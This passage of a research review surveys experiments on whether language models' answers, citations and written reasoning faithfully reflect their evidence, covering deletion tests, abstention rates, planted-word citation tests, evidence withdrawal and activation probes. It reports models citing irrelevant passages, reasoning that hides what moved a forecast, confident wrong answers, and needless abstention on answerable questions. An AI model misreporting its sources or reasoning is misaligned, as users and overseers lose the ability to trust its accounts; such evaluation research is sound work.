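The BNR has the same limitation, since it also comes from removing one step at a time. We should expect a low rate if a dataset's passages repeat or imply each other's facts.

Deleting one piece of text at a time works much better when the evidence is in one place and the model can't answer from memory. Allchin took questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and replaced the true answers in the passages with substitutes that a model couldn't have memorised. Hiding one sentence at a time then identified the annotated sentence in 92% of the examples.

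### When the remaining context is inadequate

After a deletion, a model can give the right answer, give a wrong one or decline to answer (abstain). The BNR counts wrong answers and abstentions alike, because the model has lost the right answer in both cases. But the difference matters to someone relying on the system. If an operator removes an outdated document, a reply that the remaining sources don't answer the question is much safer than a confident wrong answer.

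In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that a model should answer correctly if the context and its parametric memory together hold enough information, and otherwise abstain or ask for more. By this standard, a model that remembers the date 1037 for the Seljuk Empire may still give it after someone deletes every passage containing it. It shouldn't cite a remaining passage that doesn't support the date. If its instructions limit it to the passages, it should say they don't contain the date, even if it remembers it.

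Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false, because the definition doesn't depend on knowing the true answer.

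People applied this definition to 115 deliberately difficult questions and judged that 52 lacked sufficient context. The table shows, as percentages, how five models responded to those 52.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1 | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8 | 36.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0 | 40.4 | 9.6 |

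The models answered instead of abstaining in 27% to 50% of cases. For every model except GPT-4o, most of these answers were wrong.

The leading models answered correctly without sufficient context more often on three larger datasets, where an automatic rater judged the context. Joren and colleagues put the share of correct answers at 35% to 62%, and attribute most of them to memory. Making a model abstain whenever its context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. The rater also classified the context as insufficient for 55% of MuSiQue questions, even though the dataset supplies passages meant to support the answer. Either the rater was too strict, or many of these questions require knowledge or inference beyond what their makers marked. In the second case, deleting the marked evidence would remove only part of what the model needed.

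Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given retrieved context. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. They suggest that the presence of context alone makes models more confident. But some of this drop is desirable, because the figures combine questions whose context was sufficient with questions whose context was not.

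Jain and Vedam's experiment shows a related sign of overconfidence. They measured the gap between a model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and its correctness, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After they removed a passage, Qwen-3 8B's average gap on HotpotQA was 0.64, and it was right 28.5% of the time. Its confidence in wrong answers must have averaged about 0.5 even if it had reported zero confidence in every correct answer, so the actual average was probably higher.

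### Newer results on abstention

All five models in the table date from 2024, but many later models have the same problem. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused between 0.3% and 29.7% of the questions with sufficient evidence.

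A model can abstain more often without judging the evidence better. Qwen3-14B answered 41% of the insufficient cases, compared with 49% for the larger Qwen3-32B, but it also refused 27% of the sufficient cases, compared with 12% for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues built a separate program that checks the evidence before the model runs. It lowered the average share of insufficient cases answered from 64% to 51%, but it also lowered the share of sufficient cases answered from 86% to 78%.

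More reasoning does not necessarily help a model abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a model may recognise that a question lacks necessary information, continue reasoning and give a definite answer anyway. If so, better detection alone won't fix the problem, because the model doesn't act on what it has recognised.

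*When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions but left an "insufficient information" option. Even the better models chose that option in fewer than 40% of cases. This differs from deleting evidence because the facts of the case remained and only the right answer was missing. A model may pick the closest option because it treats the list as if it must contain the right answer.

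Some of the newest models abstain far more reliably, at least when the task offers abstention as an answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models that use tools to answer questions about satellite images. Twelve questions had insufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of their 36 runs, but Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

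Several of these models also abstained when they could have found the answer. On questions that required recognising something in an image, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained in 30%, 39% and 43% of runs respectively, mostly without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 answered some of the same questions correctly in all three attempts, so the evidence for those questions was available.

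A model can wrongly abstain even when it has all the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that retrieves passages and has a 9-billion-parameter model judge a claim. In the easier of its settings, the system wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking enough information. For 33 of these, the model had all the evidence that annotators considered necessary. The model itself abstained in 15 of those cases, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the system's automatic checks overturned.

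A deletion test on such a system could easily mislead, because a system that abstains after losing a marked passage may have done so for some reason other than needing that passage. The tester should record abstentions separately from wrong answers, and compare how often they occur after the deletion, after a control deletion and with the full context. The control should remove the same number of passages, because a model could learn to abstain when it sees few passages, without checking whether they contain the answer. Chen and colleagues found that in one dataset the number of passages alone could distinguish sufficient from insufficient evidence 89% of the time.

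## Experiments that move a citation by planting words

Unlike a deletion test, which checks whether the answer changes, a planting test checks whether the citation changes. The experimenter copies a few words of the model's answer into a passage that the model did not cite for it, leaves the original source in place and runs the model again. If the model now cites the altered passage, a few matching words were enough to make it do so.

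Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. They added four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the context and supported the answer.

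### The original experiment on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues first posted the test in December 2024. It follows from their condition that, for citations to be faithful, adding irrelevant documents should not change what the model cites if its answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model received five passages for each of 1,444 real questions that Wikipedia can answer. The planted phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", were usually about four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

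The table shows how often the model cited the altered passage for the planted phrase.

| Where the phrase went | Tests | Phrase appeared in the new answer | Altered passage cited for it | Share of answers with the phrase | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
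| A passage cited for something else in the answer | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues' rates of 12%, 57% and 55% exclude answers that no longer contained the phrase, since those had no matching citation to compare. That is reasonable, but it makes the rates higher than they would be as a share of all tests.

Sometimes the model added a citation instead of moving one. In one example, it said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well as passages 1 and 2. Command R+ cited about three passages per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping another. An irrelevant extra citation is an error, but a reader can still find the right source beside it.

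The 57% was measured when words were planted, so it is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The published abstract nevertheless says that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a share of the citations in current systems. The original paper's conclusion is more accurate because it applies the 57% to the insertions. Abbas and colleagues also point out that the figure comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, rather than to estimate how common it is. The true share for ordinary citations could be much lower, or even higher, since a citation that does not move may also be unfaithful.

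A planting test needs a control for the same reason a deletion test does, but Wallat and colleagues did not report one. For the random passages, the control would have been to add the same passage without the planted phrase.

### Subtracting what happens without planting

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with such a control. For each type of passage, they calculated

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

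Khan and Bhuyan used five retrieved passages per question and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three of these (NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID) draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages. The model had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so the altered passage could gain a citation only by replacing another. They took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence and planted them in a passage. They then found the closest matching sentence in the new answer and checked which passage it cited. Unlike Wallat and colleagues, they counted every test, whether or not the planted words appeared in the new answer.

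The effect of planting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points, was as follows.

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 (52 of 371) | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 (29 of 319) | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 (64 of 433) | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 (25 of 864) | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The researchers' main measure uses retrieved passages that the model had not cited for a given sentence. The control is the original context, without the planted words, so the control rate is zero by design. They didn't rerun the model for this control, so the zero assumes that it always gives the same output for the same input. Any error from this assumption is probably small. When they inserted a passage from another question without planting any words, which did require new runs, the models they tested cited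 it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the original answers cited them, so the control rate was 100%. They first counted whether the model cited the altered passage anywhere in its new answer, which it did in 79% to 90% of cases. Subtracting the control turns an apparently strong effect into a drop of 10 to 21 points. The drop doesn't mean that planted words discourage the model from citing a passage, because any disturbance can only lower a rate that starts at 100%.

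The last column of the table uses the stricter count, which includes only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words. By that count, planting did have an effect, although only RAGTruth had enough questions of this type for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the planted phrase, so the correction doesn't overturn their 55% figure.

Khan and Bhuyan summarise their main result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. This fits NQ and HAGRID, but the combined rate for the three Wikipedia datasets is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Like the 57%, this rate was measured after the researchers planted words in the passages, and none of these citations had moved before that.

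The gap between 14% and 57% has several possible causes. One is that Command R+ could add citations, while Qwen had to replace one. The studies also differed in the model, the planted phrases, the retrieval method and which answers they counted. The low rate on RAGTruth shows that the choice of questions matters too, though Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether its web text or longer answers were responsible.

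### Agents trained to find correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can calculate by checking the output.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewards only a final answer that exactly matches the reference answer. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a reward for word overlap with the reference answer and for following the required format. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for evidence. Its agent copies relevant text from its search results, and a separate model has to answer the question from that text. This tests whether the evidence is sufficient for another model, but not whether the agent used it. None of the three rewards depends on which passage the agent cites for a sentence.

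The table shows the percentage of citations that moved to a retrieved but uncited passage after planting.

| Dataset | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent clearly improved on the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch did slightly better on some datasets and slightly worse on others, and all these differences could be due to chance. R-Search did worse on all four, but only its increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search might follow planted words more readily because its training rewarded it for copying text that contains an answer, but nobody has tested this.

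The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 7 points. If training had halved the rate on NQ, the experiment would probably have detected it, but it could have missed a smaller improvement.

The agents had also been trained to run their own searches over several turns, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once with citations. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' results come from partly different questions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the agents might cite differently when they can search. Their study also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the extra training.

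### Word matching or obedience

A moved citation shows that the model's choice of source is sensitive to wording. The new choice may not be wrong, though, because the altered passage now contains words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to use only the numbered passages, and they acknowledge that citing a passage containing the claim's words could count as obeying that instruction. They also acknowledge that they have not checked by hand how often this explains a moved citation.

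Their rule for choosing words makes the problem worse. In the sentence "Heath Ledger plays the Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight", three runs of four words tie for the longest, with 19 letters each:

- "Heath Ledger plays the" names the actor but breaks off before the role.
- "Ledger plays the Joker" states almost the whole answer.
- "Batman: The Dark Knight" only repeats the question.

If the experimenter plants the second phrase, the passage arguably supports the answer. Even the first phrase comes close to supporting it in a plot summary about the Joker, because a reader can easily supply the missing word. Only the third phrase would make it clear that a citation moved because the model matched words without regard to their meaning.

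Passages from other questions are better for this purpose, because their subject doesn't help to complete the planted phrase. Planting words in them had a smaller effect in all four datasets, but still moved 2% to 11% of citations. Some of the effect on the retrieved passages may therefore depend on their subject. Such dependence was probably common in NQ, where all five passages came from a single document for 37% of the questions.

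Obedience to the instruction also doesn't fully explain why the model cited passage 4. The instruction gave it no reason to prefer that passage to passage 1. Passage 1 stated the answer in full, so even if both were acceptable sources, the model chose the weaker one.

Other evidence suggests that models rely on matching words. Van Dort and Heuss found signs inside a different model that its decision to cite depends heavily on whether the same name appears in the question and the document. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that rate a passage's relevance to a search query. The researchers added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had judged irrelevant. A sentence that shared words with the query raised the ratings even when it did not share the query's meaning.

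That study also used sentences with the query's meaning but none of its words, and a planting test could include such sentences too. One version would plant a sentence that contains the answer's words but doesn't state the answer, such as "Heath Ledger never appeared in this episode". Another would plant a sentence that states the answer in different words. The citation should move to the first sentence more often if the model matches words, and to the second if it selects sentences that support the answer.

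### Where the answer came from

Even a clear case of word matching leaves the origin of the answer unknown. When the model cited the television episode, it could have arrived at "Heath Ledger" in three ways:

- It read the name in passage 1, then chose a citation by matching words.
- It remembered the name from training, then chose a citation in the same way.
- It took the name from the words planted in passage 4.

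If the model read the name in passage 1 both times, its original citation was faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, which does not require a good reason for choosing the citation. A citation that moves in a planting test may therefore have been faithful before the test.

A citation that doesn't move isn't necessarily faithful either. A model that remembers the answer and cites the closest match might keep citing the article about Ledger, because that article shares more words with the answer than the altered plot summary does.

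The moved citation is also easier to catch than one that is correct but post-rationalised. A plot summary that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" is a poor source, and a reader who opened it would probably notice. A planting test shows that the model sometimes picks sources superficially. This makes it more plausible that some of its correct citations are post-rationalised, but the test doesn't identify any.

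One check by Wallat and colleagues bears on where the answers came from. When Command R+ had cited the altered passage, they gave it that passage alone, and it produced the original statement in only 14% to 21% of cases. When they gave it all the passages it had originally cited, it did so in about 30% to 41%. They conclude that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The originally cited passages also failed to bring back the statement more than half the time, so a failure doesn't show that a passage lacks the claim. Wallat and colleagues also don't report a run with no passages, so the model's memory could account for some of the 14% to 21%.

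The tester can learn more by deleting passage 1 after the citation has moved. If the model then stops giving the answer, even though the planted words are still there, and a control deletion has no such effect, the answer depended on passage 1 while the model was citing passage 4. The citation therefore pointed to the wrong source. If the model keeps its answer, the tester can delete the planted words too. If the model stops giving the answer only then, the answer could have come from those words. If the model still gives the answer after both deletions, it may have remembered it or found it elsewhere in the context.

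Abbas and colleagues' test, which changes a value throughout the passages, gives more direct evidence of where an answer comes from. On a different dataset, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 8.2% of classifiable cases. Across six models, the rate ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. The rate also depends on the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away, presumably because a model is more likely to reject an implausible date. The 8.2% and Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0% measure different things, since a model can take every answer from its passages and still cite the wrong ones.

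Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training, with a penalty whenever a citation moves to the passage containing the planted words. This could make models harder to mislead, but Khan and Bhuyan always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the last few words. Varying the position would prevent this. The penalty would still miss a model that answered from memory and then cited a supporting passage.

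## Withdrawing evidence during a conversation

Withdrawing evidence means telling the model, in a new message, to stop relying on part of a text it has already read. The original text and the model's earlier answer stay in the context, whereas in a deletion test the model answers in a fresh run and never sees the deleted evidence. In conversations, people withdraw evidence more often than they delete it.

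A model's next answer can depend on whether it sees its earlier one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, in most cases after giving it advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. The researchers also found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. Withdrawing evidence could therefore push a model either way, since seeing its earlier answer makes it more likely to keep that answer, but the withdrawal may affect it as criticism would.

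Deleting one message partway through a conversation also differs from a fresh run, because later replies can still reveal what the message said. In an example from Ohrimenko's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris. If someone deletes that message and the chatbot's acknowledgement, a reader can still work out the user's location from two later replies. Ohrimenko therefore counts a message as deleted only if every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, directly or through other replies, is deleted too.

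### When the answer should stay

Withdrawing a statement removes it as a reason without asserting that it is false. The model should then give the answer that the remaining evidence supports, which may be the same one. If a user withdraws passage 2 in the Seljuk example and passage 4 also gives 1037, the model should still answer "1037".

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. In the simplest task, a model chooses one of three candidates. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. B has priority, so the model should choose B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The model should now choose B only if B has the highest score.

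| Version | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay | 7 | 9 | 5 | B | B |
| Answer should change | 9 | 7 | 5 | B | A |

Ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, got almost every initial question right. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. Writing a brief reason before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5% and left the 93.1% almost unchanged, at 91.8%.

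The 46.7% is an average across models with very different scores. Qwen3-32B kept the right answer 97.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for OLMo-3-7B. A model that dropped B along with B's priority, then chose the better of the other two, would score 0% when the answer should stay and 100% when it should change. OLMo-3-7B scored 0.2% and 98.9%, so it probably did something close to this.

Some of the written reasons show the same mistake. In one case the scores were U 701, X 774 and S 837, and the user withdrew S's priority. Gemma 3 12B and 27B stated the rule correctly, then wrote that X had the highest score, at 774. Llama 3.1 8B recited the rule and chose X without comparing any scores. Two Qwen models noted that S still had the highest score and kept S. When Park and colleagues swapped the scores of X and S, all five models correctly chose X. A model can therefore reach the right new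 answer by ignoring a candidate it should have considered. This example doesn't show how common the mistake is, because Park and colleagues picked a case that produced many errors.

If a model changes its answer when a tester withdraws evidence it cited, the withdrawal affected the model, but this does not prove that the model relies on evidence properly. Suppose a model cites S's priority as its reason for choosing S, and switches to X when the tester withdraws the priority. In the version where S still has the highest score, that switch is a mistake. Keeping S would not prove rationalisation either, since a model that chose S for the priority could keep it for the score.

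The wording of the withdrawal may also cause some of the changes, because it names the candidate and the model could take that as a hint to choose someone else. A tester could check this by running the model again from the start without the priority statement. If the model then chooses S by score, the conversation caused the switch to X, rather than the loss of the evidence.

### Three other datasets

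Park and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three existing datasets. In bAbI, a model reads reports of people's movements and says where someone is. In the other two, it decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given a set of premises (FOLIO) or facts and rules (ProofWriter). The table shows average accuracy for the ten models, in percent.

| Dataset | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should stay, with written reason | Should change | Should change, with written reason |
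|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

bAbI has the opposite pattern. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, she is in the garden. When the user withdraws the second report, the answer should change to the kitchen, and without a written reason the models did worse on these cases than on those where the answer should stay. Some of them may simply have repeated the garden. They could also have answered "unknown", which the instructions allowed, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two errors.

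The "should stay" cases in bAbI are also easier than those about candidates, because the user withdraws a report that the answer wasn't based on, either an earlier one about Mary or one about someone else. The same is true of the FOLIO examples that Park and colleagues give, such as withdrawing "Anna is a teacher" from an argument about a cat. In these cases the model only has to recognise that the withdrawal is irrelevant, whereas in the candidate task it has to find a second reason after losing the first.

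The FOLIO figures need some care because, when the answer should change, it always becomes "unknown". A model that gives this answer after every withdrawal therefore gets all of those cases right and all of the others wrong. Park and colleagues also scored every case, including those where the model's first answer was wrong. A model that wrongly answered "unknown" at first could be right after the withdrawal by repeating that answer, which helps explain why accuracy rose from 63.1% to 81.3%. The 500 test cases are also variants of only 24 original problems.

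Some ProofWriter cases have a second valid way to derive the answer. In one, the user withdraws the fact that the bald eagle is blue, but this still follows from the fact that it is big and the rule that if it is big, then it is blue. All five models that wrote a reason got this case wrong. Llama 3.1 8B found the rule but failed to apply it. When the user also withdrew the rule, Qwen3-14B wrote that nothing remaining supported the statement, then answered "false" instead of "unknown".

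Whether a model changes its answer too often or too rarely depends on the task. Without a written reason, Qwen3-4B scored 29.2% on the candidates task when the answer should stay and 100% when it should change. On ProofWriter, it scored 49.0% and 15.4%, respectively. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) also tested Qwen3-4B on ProofWriter questions and found that it never gave the right answer after losing the supporting premise. The whole test of this model had only 20 cases, but the result fits the low score that Park and colleagues found. Dhanda calls keeping an outdated answer "inertia" and changing one that should stay "over-flip".

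Larger models also have these problems. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that when the evidence changed repeatedly, the models held on to retracted information and also dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer commercial models on 474 games that run as computer programs. In a simple game, the program picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model asks questions such as whether the number is odd before submitting a guess. In one experiment, the program gave a false answer to the model's second question and corrected it on the next turn. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 49% to 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 74% to 58%. Across four models, the correction lowered success rates by 5 to 17 percentage points, while adding irrelevant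 text lowered them by 1 to 6. The irrelevant text is a rough control, but the difference suggests that the correction did more harm than extra text alone.

### Instructions and training

Telling a model to reconsider helped only a little. Park and colleagues gave five of the models several kinds of instruction after the withdrawal. The most useful instruction was to answer from the remaining evidence and keep the previous answer if that evidence still supported it. Averaged over the four datasets, this raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same and by 1.9 when it should change. General advice to be careful and accurate raised accuracy by 1.4 points in the first case and lowered it by 1.7 in the second.

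In cases where the answer should stay, the instruction explaining what a withdrawal means produced its largest gain, 8.6 points, on the candidate task. General advice produced a gain of 7.0 points on the same task, so little of the improvement came from the explanation. Even these small differences are uncertain, because the researchers generated the first answers separately for the runs without an instruction.

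In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) found a similar result with a different task. The models they tested read a long stream of updates, such as a series of blood pressure readings, and had to report the latest value of each item. The models often gave an older value instead, and did so more often as the updates accumulated. Telling them to forget the earlier values, or marking those values as outdated, helped only slightly. A tester therefore can't assume that telling a model to ignore a passage has the same effect as deleting it.

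Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of one task, worked much better. Park and colleagues trained the five models separately on each dataset. When the answer should stay, average accuracy rose by 44.5 percentage points on candidates, 31.5 on bAbI, 36.1 on FOLIO and 53.2 on ProofWriter. When the answer should change, average accuracy rose by between 2.3 and 44.7 points. The models can't have improved by learning to always repeat their answer, because the training data contained equal numbers of both cases.

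Models trained only on the candidate task could have learned a different shortcut, picking the candidate with the highest score without working out what the withdrawal had changed. In that task, the highest-scoring candidate is always the right answer after a withdrawal. The results on other datasets fit this explanation. These models improved by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI when the answer should stay the same, but got 3.6 points worse on FOLIO when it should change.

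### Asking models which evidence they need

Park and colleagues also asked all ten models whether what they retained from their first assessment was enough to answer again, or whether they needed to revisit the original evidence. When no evidence had been withdrawn, the models reported needing to revisit it in at most 4% of cases on average. Withdrawing evidence raised this rate, but how much depended on how the researchers worded the question.

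On bAbI, FOLIO and ProofWriter, the models less often reported a need to revisit the evidence when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. This lower rate may often be reasonable, so it may not be related to their mistakes. If a user withdraws a report about someone other than Mary, there is little need to recheck where Mary went. On the candidate task, where the scores matter in both versions, the two rates were similar. All these rates come from self-reports, which don't show whether a model used the evidence again.

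Fan and colleagues tested a more specific kind of self-report. They gave a model the answers to every question it could have asked in a game and had it solve the game. They then asked the model which observations it could do without, removed those, and had it solve the game again.

| Model | Solved with all observations | Solved after removal | Share of observations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 46.3% | 33.0% | 62% |
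| DeepSeek 3.2 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.8% | 37.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8% | 48.9% | 83% |

The success rate fell by about 30% of its original value for three of the models and by 57% for DeepSeek 3.2. Fan and colleagues conclude that models are better at using evidence than at identifying which evidence is essential.

The number game shows how easy it is to make this mistake. Suppose the hidden number is 3, and the observations are that it is odd, that it is greater than 2, that it is 3, and that it is not 1, 2 or 4. Any one of these six observations is unnecessary, because the other five still determine the answer. A model that judges each observation separately may list all six as unnecessary, leaving no evidence for its answer. Deleting passages one at a time has the same redundancy problem, but here it arises in the model's own judgement.

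The same example shows that discarding a large share of the evidence isn't necessarily an error. "The number is 3" is enough on its own, so a model could correctly discard the other five observations, or 83% of the total.

Some of the drop in success may also occur because the game is harder with less evidence, even when what remains is sufficient. For example, a model could correctly judge that "odd" and "greater than 2" together determine the answer, keep only those, and then fail to combine them. Deleting the same amount of evidence as a control would show how much of the drop comes from having less evidence. When the observations fully determine the answer, a program could also check whether those the model kept still do, which would separate bad judgements about evidence from failures to use it.

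## Evidence from written reasoning, word probabilities and activations

Most deletion tests look for an answer that stays the same after the evidence is removed. The answer can also change while the model's written reasoning for it stays the same. This is potentially stronger evidence against an explanation, because a changed answer shows that the deleted text influenced it, provided that the change is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The explanations that listed deciding factors also sometimes left out something that had changed the decision.

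### When the forecast moves and the reasoning does not

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict events. The model reads a question and several news articles, writes out its reasoning, then gives a short answer and the probability that this answer is right. One question in the dataset is where a rapper's first court hearing will take place.

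The researchers took 354 questions that came with at least one article and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 deletions. They ran each version three times and compared it with three runs on the original prompt:

change in forecast = |average stated probability with all articles − average without one article|

change in reasoning = average similarity among the original texts − average similarity between the original and new texts

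The similarity of two texts is the average of two scores, one for shared words and one for matching sequences of characters. The second formula accounts for the model wording its reasoning differently each time. Suppose the three original texts have an average similarity of 0.50. If their similarity to the texts written without an article is also 0.50, the change is 0, no more than a rerun would produce. If that similarity is 0.42, the change is 0.08.

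The forecast moved by more than 0.05 after 460 of the 1,303 deletions. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, which Sarfati and colleagues call stealth influence. Across all the deletions, the size of the change in the forecast was only weakly correlated with the size of the change in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215).

Three runs per prompt are too few to show that removing the article caused a shift of 0.05. If the stated probability varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.07, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 0.05 about 38% of the time, even with the article left in. The observed share was 35%. The real variation may be smaller than 0.07. Sarfati and colleagues planned to check that the shifts exceeded the variation between identical runs, but they give no figure for this alongside their results.

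Noise would also produce cases that look like stealth influence. If an article had no effect, the change in reasoning should fall at or below zero about half the time. So if 214 of the 460 shifts were noise, they could account for all 107 cases.

Like ProvenAI's influence score, the similarity score compares wording rather than meaning. If the model's conclusion changes from "likely" to "unlikely", nearly all the words may still match. The score could also fall when the argument hasn't changed, because the researchers renumbered the remaining articles after each deletion, and "article 4" could become "article 3" in the model's reasoning. A more direct test would be to check whether the original reasoning had mentioned the article that turned out to matter. The researchers recorded whether each text cited the removed article, but they didn't use that record to calculate the 23%.

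The forecast measure can also miss a changed answer, because the stated probability refers to whatever answer the model gave in that run. If the model switches from one court to another and is 60% confident both times, the change in forecast is zero. The 460 cases are those in which the model's confidence changed.

The same model acknowledged the influence of articles much more often when the researchers had planted them. They added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to each of 489 questions, and had Claude Sonnet judge whether the reasoning mentioned it. For 81.2% of the questions, the forecasting model adopted the false evidence and cited it. For another 14.7%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt the false evidence. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it for only 12 questions, or 2.9% of those where the article had influenced it.

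The 23% and the 2.9% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the model conceals real evidence more than planted evidence. Sarfati and colleagues warn that the two rates have different denominators. The measures also differ, since a judge looked for mentions of the planted articles, while the deletion test compared wording. In addition, the planted articles were still there for the model to mention, while the deleted ones were not.

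### Reading confidence from activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers without altering the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the forecaster's final answer would be correct, then measured how much the probe's estimate changed when they removed or planted an article.

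Changes in the probe's estimate and in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.565 and went in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 stealth cases, the estimate moved by 0.065 on average, and it moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. The researchers describe the probe as a lie detector for reasoning that leaves out an influence.

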